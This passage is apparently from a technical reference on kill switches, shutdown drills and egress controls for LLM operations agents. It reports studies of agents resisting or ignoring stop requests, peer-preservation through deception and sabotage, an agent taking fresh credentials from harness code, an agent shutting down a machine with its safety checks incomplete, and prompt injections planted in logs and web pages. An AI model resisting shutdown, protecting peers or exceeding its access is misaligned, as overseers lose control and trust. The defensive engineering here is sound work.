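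The code stops only the loop it belongs to, so a kill switch still needs its other layers. It also can't act until a tool returns a result. If the agent had started a ten-minute command, the harness would find the halt text only when the command finished.

The retailer should also take its stop orders from a setting in the egress proxy, which only engineers can change. If the harness instead obeyed halt text in any tool output, a customer could type that text in the address field and stop the outage agent whenever it read the log.

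### Signed requests and planted ones

Newer models are much more likely to stop when asked, at least if they can check who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models by cutting recorded agent sessions at one of ten points and adding a request to stop. The agent could use a tool to check the request's digital signature and see whether it came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on command-line tasks.

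Those rates are low for one agent but less comfortable for several. If eight agents each had a 3.6% chance of carrying on, and their responses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.964^8 ≈ 25%.

In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. Some agents put off stopping to finish or submit their work. Others treated a warning that their token budget was nearly used up as a reason to work faster, even though the warning included an instruction to stop.

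Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without signatures, and tests in which they planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read during its task. The correct response to a planted request was to continue the task. The table covers the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
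| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed their operator most reliably were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. Fable 5 stopped for only one, but it carried on after 23% of the operator's unsigned requests. Much of this failure to stop may be reasonable caution, since Fable 5 always stopped on these tasks when it could check the signature. The first two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the unsigned tests used one point in each session instead of ten.

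An attacker could exploit an agent that stops too readily. Someone who had broken into a checkout service, for example, could leave a stop request in its log so that an agent investigating a fault there would stop work. Signed requests reduce this risk, but if the harness or proxy enforces stops, the model doesn't have to evaluate the request.

The tests of command-line tasks and software repairs replayed old sessions and recorded the model's next response without running its commands. They therefore show whether a model tried to continue, but not what damage it would have done. In 77% of the cases where a model carried on without a signature, it registered no refusal or delay, so an engineer watching for an explicit "no" would miss them.

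Researchers disagree about how widespread resistance to shutdown is. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues in reply that most of the results for twelve of those models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The retailer doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because even if resistance is rare, a stop that works only when the model complies will sometimes fail.

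### When several agents are running

Stopping one agent may not be enough if others have already used its work. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested this in a smart-home system where a planning agent gave an assistant a faulty schedule. The assistant read the schedule and began sending wrong commands to a lamp. Blocking the schedule at its source after an alert identified it as faulty had no effect, and 13 more wrong commands went through. Blocking every command to every device stopped the wrong commands but also disabled an unrelated automation agent.

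Across this service and seven other workflows, cancelling requests that were already waiting when the alert came would have stopped at most one of 76 preventable actions. Agents that had read the faulty data and were still working sent the other 75 after the alert.

Airlock records which agent reads what. After an alert, it uses this record to find every agent that used the faulty data, and pauses those agents or blocks their actions. In the smart-home test, it stopped all 13 wrong commands and let the automation agent send all ten of its own commands. It couldn't save the assistant's answers, because the faulty schedule had already affected the whole conversation. The built-in controls in LangGraph and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, either contained at most a third of faults or preserved at most 16% of healthy work.

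Those figures come from the team that built Airlock, and the method works only if an alert correctly identifies the faulty data and all messages between agents pass through its software. Agents with a hidden channel, like the message board on OpenAI's package mirror, could spread data without leaving a record. If its eight agents share notes, the retailer should log which agent reads each note. Without that log, stopping all eight is safer.

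Agents may also interfere with one another's shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models using deception and sabotage to keep other models from being switched off. The researchers call this peer preservation.

Another model's presence can also affect how a model responds to its own shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models faced shutdown decisions with and without information about a peer. With a peer, the rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Responses ranged from overriding the shutdown to complying fully.

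These tests used laboratory scenarios built around shutdown, which may themselves prompt unusual behaviour, and three of the four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) are well over a year old. The retailer therefore can't use the results to estimate how often its own agents would interfere. The results are still a good reason not to make one agent responsible for stopping another.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) recommends separating agents' roles, keeping monitoring independent, and hiding from each agent which models the others run on. Hiding identities takes little work, but it depends on the models not guessing them, so separation is more reliable. An agent could still watch the retailer's other agents and raise an alarm, but the stop command should go from an engineer or a simple circuit breaker straight to the proxy. No agent should be able to delay or change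 the command, or restore another agent's access.

### Signalling to someone else's agent

The retailer controls the harness, credentials and network of its outage agent, but not those of a stranger's agent that visits its shop to collect customers' details. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a web page could stop such an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 harmful requests and 250 legitimate tasks.

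The researchers compared four kinds of text, including a legal warning, a handwritten instruction to stop, and messages that software had refined through repeated trials. They counted a success when an agent stopped on first reading the text, before doing anything harmful, and left out agents that had already refused the task. The best method, AutoGuard, succeeded in 47% of cases on average. It stopped one agent 98% of the time, but averaged only 16% against agents whose owners had told them to ignore such messages, an instruction an attacker can easily add.

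These rates assume the agent reads the text. KILLBENCH places it on the second page of every visit, in a form the agent is certain to receive. A real agent might skip that page or cut the text to save space, so Lee and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit.

The text also stopped legitimate agents. An agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of its legitimate tasks with no stop text, 22% with AutoGuard, and less than 1% with the handwritten instruction. If 1,000 such agents visited the retailer's shop and ten were malicious (an invented share), then at the rates for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would stop about five of the ten and cause about 560 legitimate tasks to fail.

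Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments. That would reduce the harm to legitimate visitors, but the malicious agent's owner could still tell it to ignore the text. Controls on the retailer's own servers are better because they work regardless of what the agent reads or whether it obeys. The retailer can require a login before showing customer details, limit how many records one account can open, and block an account that exceeds the limit.

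## Kill-switch drills: what to rehearse and what to measure

The retailer's kill switch depends on its proxy, its cluster settings and an engineer who answers a page at night. Any of these can fail months before anyone needs the switch. A drill is a planned exercise in which people use the kill switch and measure whether it worked.

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* called for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and that all its activity has ended. Both checks are necessary because a rollout can continue after the agent that started it has stopped, and an idle agent may still have a working credential.

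The article recommends running these drills while agents work as a team, and giving agents no system access until they pass. The retailer can't fully follow the second recommendation, because it can only test removing production access on an agent that has it. But it can start with agents that have access to nothing valuable.

US agencies also recommend drills. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The practices can also apply to companies that deploy agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies define a control incident as one in which the agent acts without instruction from its operator or an attacker, so the term excludes prompt injection. The retailer should rehearse for both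 control incidents and prompt injection, since the engineer who gets the alert may not know the cause.

The agencies also want shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The retailer could rehearse this by switching off a monitor and timing how long the agents keep working unwatched.

### Four levels of drill

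| Drill | What people do | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through an invented incident | Missing contacts, unclear authority, steps nobody can explain | Whether any control works, or how fast |
| Stop in a test environment | Stop agents in a copy of the system | Faults in the software, restarts, half-finished changes | Differences between the copy and production |
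| Stop of a marked agent in production | Stop a harmless agent that carries a drill label | Whether the real proxy, permissions and logs work | What depends on the working agents |
| Unannounced stop of a working agent | Respond to a realistic alarm without warning | Whether staff notice and decide, and how the business copes | How often rare faults occur |

A tabletop exercise can be short. CISA's first on AI incidents, in June 2024, took four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. An hour is enough for the retailer to discover, for example, that everyone expects someone else to revoke the cloud credential.

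Engineers can safely do much more damage in a test environment. AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends deliberately causing timeouts when agents hand work to each other, corrupting the context they pass on, and sending simultaneous requests. It suggests a shared staging environment to catch repeat faults quickly, or a separate environment to limit the effects of exploratory tests. The retailer should also test the framework failures Khan found, such as a tool that finishes its work after a cancellation.

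Some of these tests should replace the model with a script that ignores the termination signal and keeps sending requests. A real model might stop by chance or by complying with the signal, which would make the kill switch appear to work even if it couldn't force a stop. Munirathinam addressed a similar problem by running the same task without a halt to confirm that the agent would otherwise have continued to the end. The retailer needs that comparison too, or it may count an agent that had finished its work as a successful stop.

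A copy never matches production exactly; it may use different network software, for instance. Stopping a marked agent in the real cluster exposes such differences, but nobody depends on that agent's work, so the drill shows little about how a stop would affect the customers and colleagues who rely on the real agents. Stopping a working agent unannounced tests those effects, but it carries the highest risk.

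None of the four shows that people could stop a much more capable agent that was trying to avoid being stopped. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

### A night-time drill with four agents

The retailer runs its full drill in production with marked agents. (The times and counts are invented.) Engineers set up an imitation shop with 300 made-up orders and a service running in 20 pods. Four agents work on the shop through the same proxy and harness as the outage agent. Their credentials work only on the imitation shop and expire at 04:00.

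- A reader takes an exchange rate from a file, writes it in shared notes, and restarts the imitation service so that it loads the new rate.
- Two converters use the rate in the notes. Each reprices one order every ten seconds.
- A disk checker does an unrelated job and never reads the notes.

An exercise leader plants the fault by moving the decimal point in the exchange rate. Models are likely to accept this kind of error. When Zhan and colleagues corrupted a booking in a shared calendar, the model that read it adopted the false booking in every run with the fault, including all 80 with one version of Qwen.

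The leader has secretly agreed with the first engineer on the rota that she won't answer, so the alert must reach her backup. The leader also blocks the backup from the proxy's control page but can still use it herself if the real outage agent needs stopping during the drill.

The backup has full authority to stop the agents. Normally he would start at the proxy, but the control page is unavailable, so he has to start with the cluster's network policy.

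| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The converters save the first wrong prices |
| 02:11:00 | A price monitor raises an alert and pages the first engineer |
| 02:16:00 | After five minutes without an answer, the system pages the backup |
| 02:17:00 | The reader restarts the imitation service, and Kubernetes begins replacing one pod every 30 seconds |
| 02:18:00 | The backup opens the alert |
| 02:19:30 | He decides to stop the agents, but the control page won't load |
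| 02:20:30 | Using offline instructions, he applies a policy that cuts off all four agents, and the repricing ends |
| 02:21:30 | He sets the number of copies to zero |
| 02:23:30 | He finds the restart still under way and pauses it |
| 02:45:00 | The leader restores access to the control page, and he revokes the agents' logins to the proxy |
| 03:19:30 | The agents are running again and the queue is clear |

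The drill needs a record of side effects that neither the agents nor the kill switch can change. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military system whose screen shows a stop order as acknowledged while a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. In the retailer's drill, the imitation shop records every change on a separate machine, so the leader doesn't have to rely on the control page.

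Zhan's team made a similar check in its smart-home tests, using the home-automation system's own record of 1,870 lamp changes. Every change matched a command that Airlock had released, and none of the 704 commands Airlock had held back reached a lamp.

If log entries arrive late, an empty log is weak evidence that the agents have stopped. When Zhan's team spread 63 agents over 63 simulated sites, the central record fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and Airlock did not confirm containment. After the stop, the drill leader should write a test entry to each log, wait for it to appear, and then watch the logs for 30 minutes, which is longer than anything the agents left running could last.

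The stop leaves 126 of the 300 orders with wrong prices and 13 of the 20 pods with the wrong exchange rate. The converters kept each old price, so engineers can undo the conversions. They should do this during the drill, because an untested recovery procedure, like an untested stop, may fail.

Meanwhile, the leader has put five fake alerts in the queue that normally starts new investigations. The alerts should stay there without starting an agent. Engineers handle any urgent ones by hand. Once the agents are running again, engineers discard alerts for faults that have cleared and release the others one at a time.

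The agents may restart when all of these conditions hold:

1. The independent record shows 30 minutes without side effects, and none of the agents' old credentials works.
2. Engineers have corrected the prices and the pods, and removed the wrong rate from the file and the shared notes.
3. The monitors, logs, allowlist and every layer of the kill switch work, including the control page.
4. Engineers have replayed the fault in the test environment, and the improved controls caught it.
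5. A second person has approved the restart and recorded the risk that remains.

The agencies' October practices include checks like the third and fourth. The drill includes the replay because removing the faulty data may not be enough. Zhan and colleagues report that after OpenAI halted its experiments and wiped its agents' message board in July, newly started agents built another within two days.

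### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Time to notice | From the first harmful action until someone who can act opens the alert | 8 minutes |
| Time to decide | From then until the order to stop | 1.5 minutes |
| Stop latency | From the order until the last side effect | 4 minutes |
| Actions after the order | Side effects in the independent record | 20 |
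| Surviving credentials and sessions | Number still usable after the stop, and for how long | 4 logins, 25.5 minutes |
| Healthy agents stopped by mistake | Agents that had not used the faulty data | 1 |
| Time to restore | From the order until normal work resumes and the queue is clear | 60 minutes |

The 20 actions after the order consisted of saving 12 wrong prices and replacing eight pods. The converters had saved 114 wrong prices before the order, so even an instant stop would have left most of the damage in place. Paging both engineers at once would have saved five minutes and prevented about 60 wrong prices, but every false alarm would then wake two people.

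The time it takes to notice a fault depends heavily on its type. In one set of tests, Zhan's team found that automatic detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, typically in about 0.2 seconds. Those detectors looked for agents that exceeded their permissions or time limits. A wrong exchange rate breaks neither limit, and the converters were acting within their permissions.

To count surviving credentials, the leader tries each one from a separate test container, using a harmless read request, because a service may still accept a credential that the settings page lists as revoked. The retailer should also plant a fake password in a log the agents read and see whether anyone adds it to the list of secrets to rotate. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies how long they would take to rotate every credential and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

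Stopping the disk checker by mistake shouldn't count against the engineer, who didn't know which agents had used the wrong rate. But the retailer can see from the figure how much a better record of who read the notes would be worth.

### Published results

As of late November 2026, no organisation appears to have published measured results from kill-switch drills on its production agents, though some may have run drills and kept the results private. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists AI incident exercises and "operationally validated" response playbooks among the work the field needs to do.

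The nearest figures come from laboratory tests and real incidents. In the main tests by Zhan's team, Airlock typically confirmed containment 0.18 seconds after an alert, but no person had to notice or decide anything. The times from real incidents were within an hour at AISI in July and about two and a half hours at OpenAI in September. These include human involvement and confusion, but each describes a single event.

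The retailer therefore has no industry average to compare itself with. It can base its own limits on the damage its agents could do per minute, and ask vendors for their drill records before buying.

### Confidence from repeated drills

Suppose a kill switch fails in a fraction *p* of drills, and the drills are independent. The chance that *n* drills in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

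*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Time needed |
|---:|---:|---|
| 12 | 22% | 3 years of quarterly drills |
| 59 | 5% | 14 months of weekly drills |
| 120 | 2.5% | 4 months of nightly drills |
| 299 | 1% | 10 months of nightly drills |

A kill switch that fails 22% of the time would still pass 12 drills in a row about one time in 20. The 22% in the first row is therefore an upper confidence limit, not the probable failure rate. If one of the 12 drills fails, the limit rises to about 34%.

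The retailer has to define failure before a drill starts, or someone will be tempted to explain away a slow result. It could, for example, define failure as any side effect more than 60 seconds after the stop order. By that definition, the night-time drill failed, even though every agent eventually stopped.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. In Zhan's main comparison of containment methods, Airlock's default method allowed no faulty action after the alert in 54 runs. The formula would put the failure rate below 5.4%, but those runs repeated seven workflows, so they provide less evidence than 54 unrelated cases. Likewise, 120 nightly stops of the same idle agent could all miss a fault that appears only during a rollout. The retailer should vary the task, the time and the failed layer between drills.

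Nightly drills also test only the automatic parts, because nobody can wake an engineer for practice 120 times in four months. The retailer should keep separate counts for the automatic parts and for the people. It should restart the count for the automatic parts after a major change, such as new network software, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

For stop latency, the slowest drill matters more than the average. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next drill will be slower than all *n* before it is 1/(*n* + 1). After 12 drills that is about 8%, so the worst result so far isn't a safe upper limit.

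### Working without the agent

A successful stop leaves the retailer without its outage agent, possibly during an outage. AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers this situation. A break-glass runbook is a set of written instructions for an operational task in an emergency. AWS recommends a quarterly tabletop, in which operators walk through the steps without carrying them out, and a full drill every six months, in which they carry out the manual procedures outside production.

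The advice concerns manual fallback when agents fail, so a company could follow it without ever testing its kill switch. AWS's example triggers would also miss many misbehaving agents. One is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, but the converters in the night-time drill registered no errors because the database accepted every wrong price. The retailer also needs triggers based on what the agents change.

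For both purposes, each runbook should state the trigger, the steps, the credentials required, the main and backup contacts, the expected completion time and the conditions for returning to automation. AWS warns that the most common and dangerous mistake is to store the runbook in a system that depends on the failed infrastructure, which is why the backup engineer in the drill had an offline copy. It also warns against procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out.

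The retailer can combine the two exercises by hiding an ordinary fault in the imitation shop and having engineers diagnose it after the agents stop. Engineers who have relied on the agents for a year may need more practice at diagnosing faults than at pressing the stop button.

### The comparison with algorithmic trading

Financial firms used software that acts faster than people can supervise it long before companies used LLM agents. On 1 August 2012, a fault led the US firm Knight Capital to place millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, an average of more than $10 million a minute, and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

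The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight's safeguards were inadequate and that the firm had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked. Drills are one way to carry out such a review. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. For the retailer, that means a circuit breaker, which needs its own drill. An engineer can create the condition that should trip the breaker and check that it trips without human help.

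*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, responded to a question about whether firms must build a single kill button for all asset types. It described the duty as being able to cancel any or all orders at any or all venues at once. A drill should likewise test whether the engineer can achieve the required stop, however many commands it takes.

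*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires the trading venue to have a separate way to cancel a member's orders, including when the member is technically unable to do so. The retailer's closest equivalent is its cloud provider, which could suspend the agent's account if the retailer could reach neither the proxy nor the cluster. A tabletop exercise should establish whom to call at the provider and whether that person would act on the retailer's request alone.

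The comparison is limited because a venue can cancel an unexecuted order, a standard object, with one message, while an agent's unfinished work may be a half-converted database or a restart in progress, and each kind needs its own procedure. The kill functionality also doesn't reverse completed trades, just as stopping the converters didn't correct their prices. Trading therefore supports having a fast, identifiable and independently available stop more than it supports any particular design.

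### Drilling in production

A production drill can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article recommends exercise credentials that expire and labels that stay attached to exercise data.

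In the retailer's drill, the proxy should refuse any request from a drill agent to a real service, and the leader should have a separate way to end the exercise. The drill needs both precautions because another agent could read an invented alert and start repairing the real checkout service.

Stopping a working agent can also disrupt anything that depends on it. Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026), from a company that sells monitoring tools for agents, recommends finding out which other agents call an agent before stopping it. Those callers should receive a clear message that the agent is unavailable, so their requests don't hang. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, advises working out in advance what a company can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

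Arthur also prefers the least disruptive stop that works, such as disabling only the refund tool when an agent is approving incorrect refunds. This is sensible when engineers know the cause. The retailer should rehearse both partial and full stops, including a case where a partial stop doesn't contain the problem and the engineer has to recognise this and use a broader one.

The case for accepting some risk is that an untested kill switch also has a cost, which nobody sees until an emergency. Suppose a drill has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault in the stop mechanism, the retailer has a 10% chance of needing that mechanism before anyone would otherwise find the fault, and a failed stop would add $50,000 of damage. The drill then prevents an expected loss of

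0.05 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $250.

If a failed drill would cost $10,000, the drill is worth running as long as the chance of failure is below 2.5%. These figures are guesses, but the risk of a drill on a marked agent with access only to an imitation shop should be well below that limit. The risk of an unannounced stop of an agent that takes customers' payments might exceed it.

If a planned ten-minute stop on a quiet morning would do serious damage, an emergency stop would probably do more. In that case, the retailer should change the agent's work so that engineers can interrupt it safely, and postpone the production drill until they have tested the change in a copy of the production system.

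For the outage agent, the retailer could reasonably stop a marked agent automatically every night, run a tabletop exercise every quarter and run the full night-time drill twice a year. After passing two full drills in a row, it can try stopping the working agent unannounced. It should do this when no outage is in progress and a second engineer is ready to take over.

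## One incident traced through all three controls

The night-time drill tests the kill switch with a fault that an exercise leader planted. A prompt injection on the outage agent would also involve the proxy and the scrubber. Suppose someone types instructions into the address field of an order, and the text ends up in the checkout log. (The incident and all its figures are invented.) The instructions tell any agent that reads them to send the checkout service's configuration to an outside server, then roll back every service in the shop to an old version.

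Two earlier mistakes make the incident worse. The retailer widened rule 5 of its proxy's policy, so the agent can change all 40 of the shop's services instead of only checkout. An engineer also typed the database password into the checkout configuration. Kubernetes takes three minutes to return a service to its old version, while the agent starts on another service every 30 seconds.

### With all three controls working

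| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Checkout slows down, and an alert starts the agent |
| 02:00:20 | The agent reads 200 log lines, including the planted instructions, which the scrubber leaves alone because they contain no secret |
| 02:00:40 | The agent prints the checkout configuration, and the scrubber replaces the password before the text goes to the model provider |
| 02:01:00 | The agent runs a command to upload the configuration to the outside server. The proxy refuses and pages the engineer on call, as it does for any attempted upload to an unlisted host |
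| 02:01:30 | The agent starts returning services to their old versions, which rule 5 permits |
| 02:04:00 | The engineer opens the alert |
| 02:05:15 | She orders the stop |
| 02:05:25 | The proxy starts refusing all the agent's requests, including its calls to the model |
| 02:07:15 | She pauses the two rollouts still in progress |

The agent changed eight services, and six of the rollouts had finished before the engineer could pause them. Neither the allowlist nor the scrubber could have prevented this, because the requests went to a permitted host and contained no secret. Rule 5 in its original form would have limited the damage to the checkout service.

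The refused upload also raised the alarm. The proxy logged the eight changes as ordinary permitted requests, so without the upload nobody would have woken the engineer at 02:01.

### The same incident without each control

| Control removed | Password sent to the model provider | Configuration sent to the outside server | Services changed | Last side effect |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| None | No | No | 8 | 02:07:15 |
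| Egress restriction | No | Yes, with the password | 28 | 02:17:15 |
| Scrubbing | Yes, in ten calls | No | 8 | 02:07:15 |
| Kill switch | No | No | 40 | 02:24:00 |

Without egress restriction, the proxy forwards requests to any host. The password leaks even though the scrubber works, because the upload command fetches the configuration again and sends it straight from the container. The retailer also loses its alarm, so the engineer sleeps until a monitor of failed payments pages her at 02:11. If she responds as quickly as before, the agent will have changed 28 services by the time the proxy cuts it off. Having no proxy at all would be worse, because the agent would have to hold its own credentials and the engineer would lose her fastest way to stop it.

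Without scrubbing, the harness sends the password to the model provider at 02:00:40 and again with each of the nine calls that follow. Nothing else about the incident changes, so an engineer who repairs the eight services may never notice the leak. The agent can also copy the password elsewhere. In one of Microsoft's cases, Azure SRE Agent found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its investigation report, and stored it in its memory with a note to leave it alone. Nobody rotating the credential would have thought to remove it from those two places.

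Without a kill switch, the engineer gets the same alert at 02:01 and has no prepared way to act on it. She can ask the agent to stop, but Munirathinam points out that there is no standard way to ask, and the agent may carry on anyway. If she deletes its pod, Kubernetes starts another copy, which may pick up the same alert and read the same log line. Removing the agent from the chat system may not help either. According to Microsoft, blocking an agent in the Microsoft 365 admin center only hides it from users there, and it keeps working fully elsewhere. MuleSoft, which sells a kill switch, says the only option on most platforms is to shut down the whole runtime, including every healthy agent in it.

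The kill switch prevents the most changes in this incident, but those changes are also the easiest damage to repair. Engineers can return 40 services to the right version, but they can't recall a configuration file from an attacker's server. Which control matters most also depends on the planted instructions. If the text had told the agent to post the configuration in the chat channel, the allowlist would have permitted it, and only the scrubber would have kept the password out of the message.

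### How the controls depend on one another

The network rule always allows traffic to the model provider, so scrubbing has to keep secrets out of those calls. Some products make that hard for customers. According to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, Azure SRE Agent's calls to the model always travel over Microsoft's own infrastructure, even when the customer routes other traffic through its own network. The customer therefore can't put a scrubber in front of the model provider.

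The product does let customers run a check, called a hook, after each tool call. But Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* explains that the hook can only withhold the whole output, not rewrite it, so it would have to withhold all 200 log lines to hide one password. Hooks in Poolside's coding agent can redact secrets from tool output before the model reads it.

The scrubber in turn depends on isolation from the agent's commands. In the retailer's set-up, the harness runs in the same container as those commands, so a script could alter or stop the scrubber. Microsoft's first design had the same weakness. In an early test, an agent's GitHub token expired, and because the agent could read the harness's code, it obtained new credentials and stored them for reuse. An agent that can do this can also bypass a kill switch that relies on credentials expiring.

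Microsoft now keeps the model's reasoning and the harness in a trusted runtime, and runs commands and model-written code in a separate virtual machine for each agent. The retailer could likewise move the harness and scrubber into their own container. Both containers would still need to deny outbound traffic by default, but only the harness would need access to the model provider, so a script could no longer send data to the provider directly.

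The egress proxy can stop the agent within seconds, provided the engineer's own connection doesn't run through it. If it did, her order at 02:05:15 might have cut her off from the cluster as well, and the last two rollouts would have finished. An agent that overloaded the proxy could also have prevented her from giving the order. Microsoft says operators can stop an Azure SRE Agent through a separate path, Azure's general management service, which has a different address and access token from the agent's own.

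Scrubbing removes evidence that investigators need. After the incident, they want to know whether the password in the configuration was the current one, and they can't tell from a placeholder. The log store still has the original log lines, but an engineer may have edited the configuration since then.

The retailer should therefore keep the original output in a protected store. The proxy already decrypts replies from the cluster, so it can encrypt a copy for the store before passing each reply to the harness. Its ordinary log should still omit the contents of the replies. The proxy should be able to add records but not read or change them, and the agent should have no route to the store. Only investigators should hold the decryption key. Because the store will accumulate working passwords, the retailer should delete records after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless an investigation needs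 them.

Azure SRE Agent takes the opposite approach. Microsoft says the agent holds raw query results only in memory and discards them when the conversation ends or the context is shortened. The agent keeps summarised results in the conversation history, according to Microsoft's *Security Overview*. Discarding the raw results protects customers' data, but if the agent has been manipulated, its summary is poor evidence of what it read.

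### Failing open or closed during an outage

The retailer most wants its agent during an outage, which is also when the machines that run the controls are most likely to break. The retailer needs to choose in advance how each control will be set during an outage.

| What breaks | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Choice for the outage agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | The agent can reach any host | The agent can reach nothing | Closed, with a second proxy running |
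| Scrubber | Raw output goes to the model provider | The agent receives no output | Withhold logs and configuration, but pass on plain numbers such as free disk space |
| Link to the stop setting | The agent makes changes that nobody can stop | The agent can do nothing | Permit reading, refuse changes |
| Protected evidence store | The agent works without a full record | The agent can do nothing | Permit reading, refuse changes |

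To apply the third row, the proxy can let the agent's permission to make changes expire every 60 seconds unless the proxy confirms that nobody has ordered a stop. A broken link then stops the agent from making changes, just as a stop order would.

Whether the agent should keep running when a control fails depends partly on why the control failed. Suppose the agent saves the retailer $5,000 in a typical outage, and a harmful run without the control would cost $500,000. Failing open is then worthwhile if the chance of a harmful run is below 1%. The invented rate from the start of this reference, one in 10,000, is far below that, so failing open is reasonable on the ordinary night that rate describes. But an attacker or the agent itself may have disabled the control. If that explains even one failure in 50, the chance of a harmful run is about 2%, and failing closed is cheaper.

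An agent that can read but not make changes can also still help engineers during an incident. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google uses AI in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping its services running. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%. That system only made suggestions, so the engineers got this benefit without letting a model change anything.

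Google also has a setting between open and closed. If an agent asks to act on its own while production is in an abnormal state, such as an outage, Google's control software can send the request to an engineer for approval. Agents may therefore have the least freedom when engineers are busiest. Google's engineers seem to accept that drawback for risky actions.

Several products fail open unless the customer changes a setting. In Azure SRE Agent, a hook that crashes lets the action proceed by default, and Microsoft warns that this silently removes the protection. Augment Code's coding agent also runs the tool if a hook crashes or times out. Augment advises customers to have security hooks block the action when they can't decide, but a crashed hook can't do this. Timeouts are a particular risk because services often write far more log text during an outage. A scrubber that times out and fails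 open would let through the largest outputs, which may contain the most secrets.

Losing the data a safety check needs can be as dangerous as a broken control. Microsoft told Azure SRE Agent to shut down certain virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in its memory and shut the machine down anyway. According to the product's documentation, when the network blocks a request, the agent reports the failure and continues with whatever data it can reach. That is suitable for a diagnosis, but software outside the model should refuse any change whose checks are incomplete.

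Failing closed can leave a change half done. If the proxy crashes after forwarding a request but before the reply arrives, the agent has no record of whether the change took effect, and a retry might make it twice. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes giving the agent a single-use permission for one exact change. If the reply is lost, the system records the outcome as unknown and treats the permission as used, so the agent can't retry.

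In He and Yu's tests, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 permissions produced exactly one success per permission. The target was a mock-up, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with a real cloud service. They also found that the system authorised a harmful change under a deliberately lax policy.

The retailer should make sure failing closed doesn't block its own engineers. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) has the Kubernetes API server check agents' changes against a rule that fails closed. The rule applies only to agents' accounts, so engineers can still repair the cluster by hand.

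### Four published designs

Podala Narasimha's paper presents a reference architecture for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. Microsoft has published its engineers' account of redesigning Azure SRE Agent and its setup documentation for customers. With Google's account, this makes four designs to compare with the retailer's, none of which describes all three controls in use.

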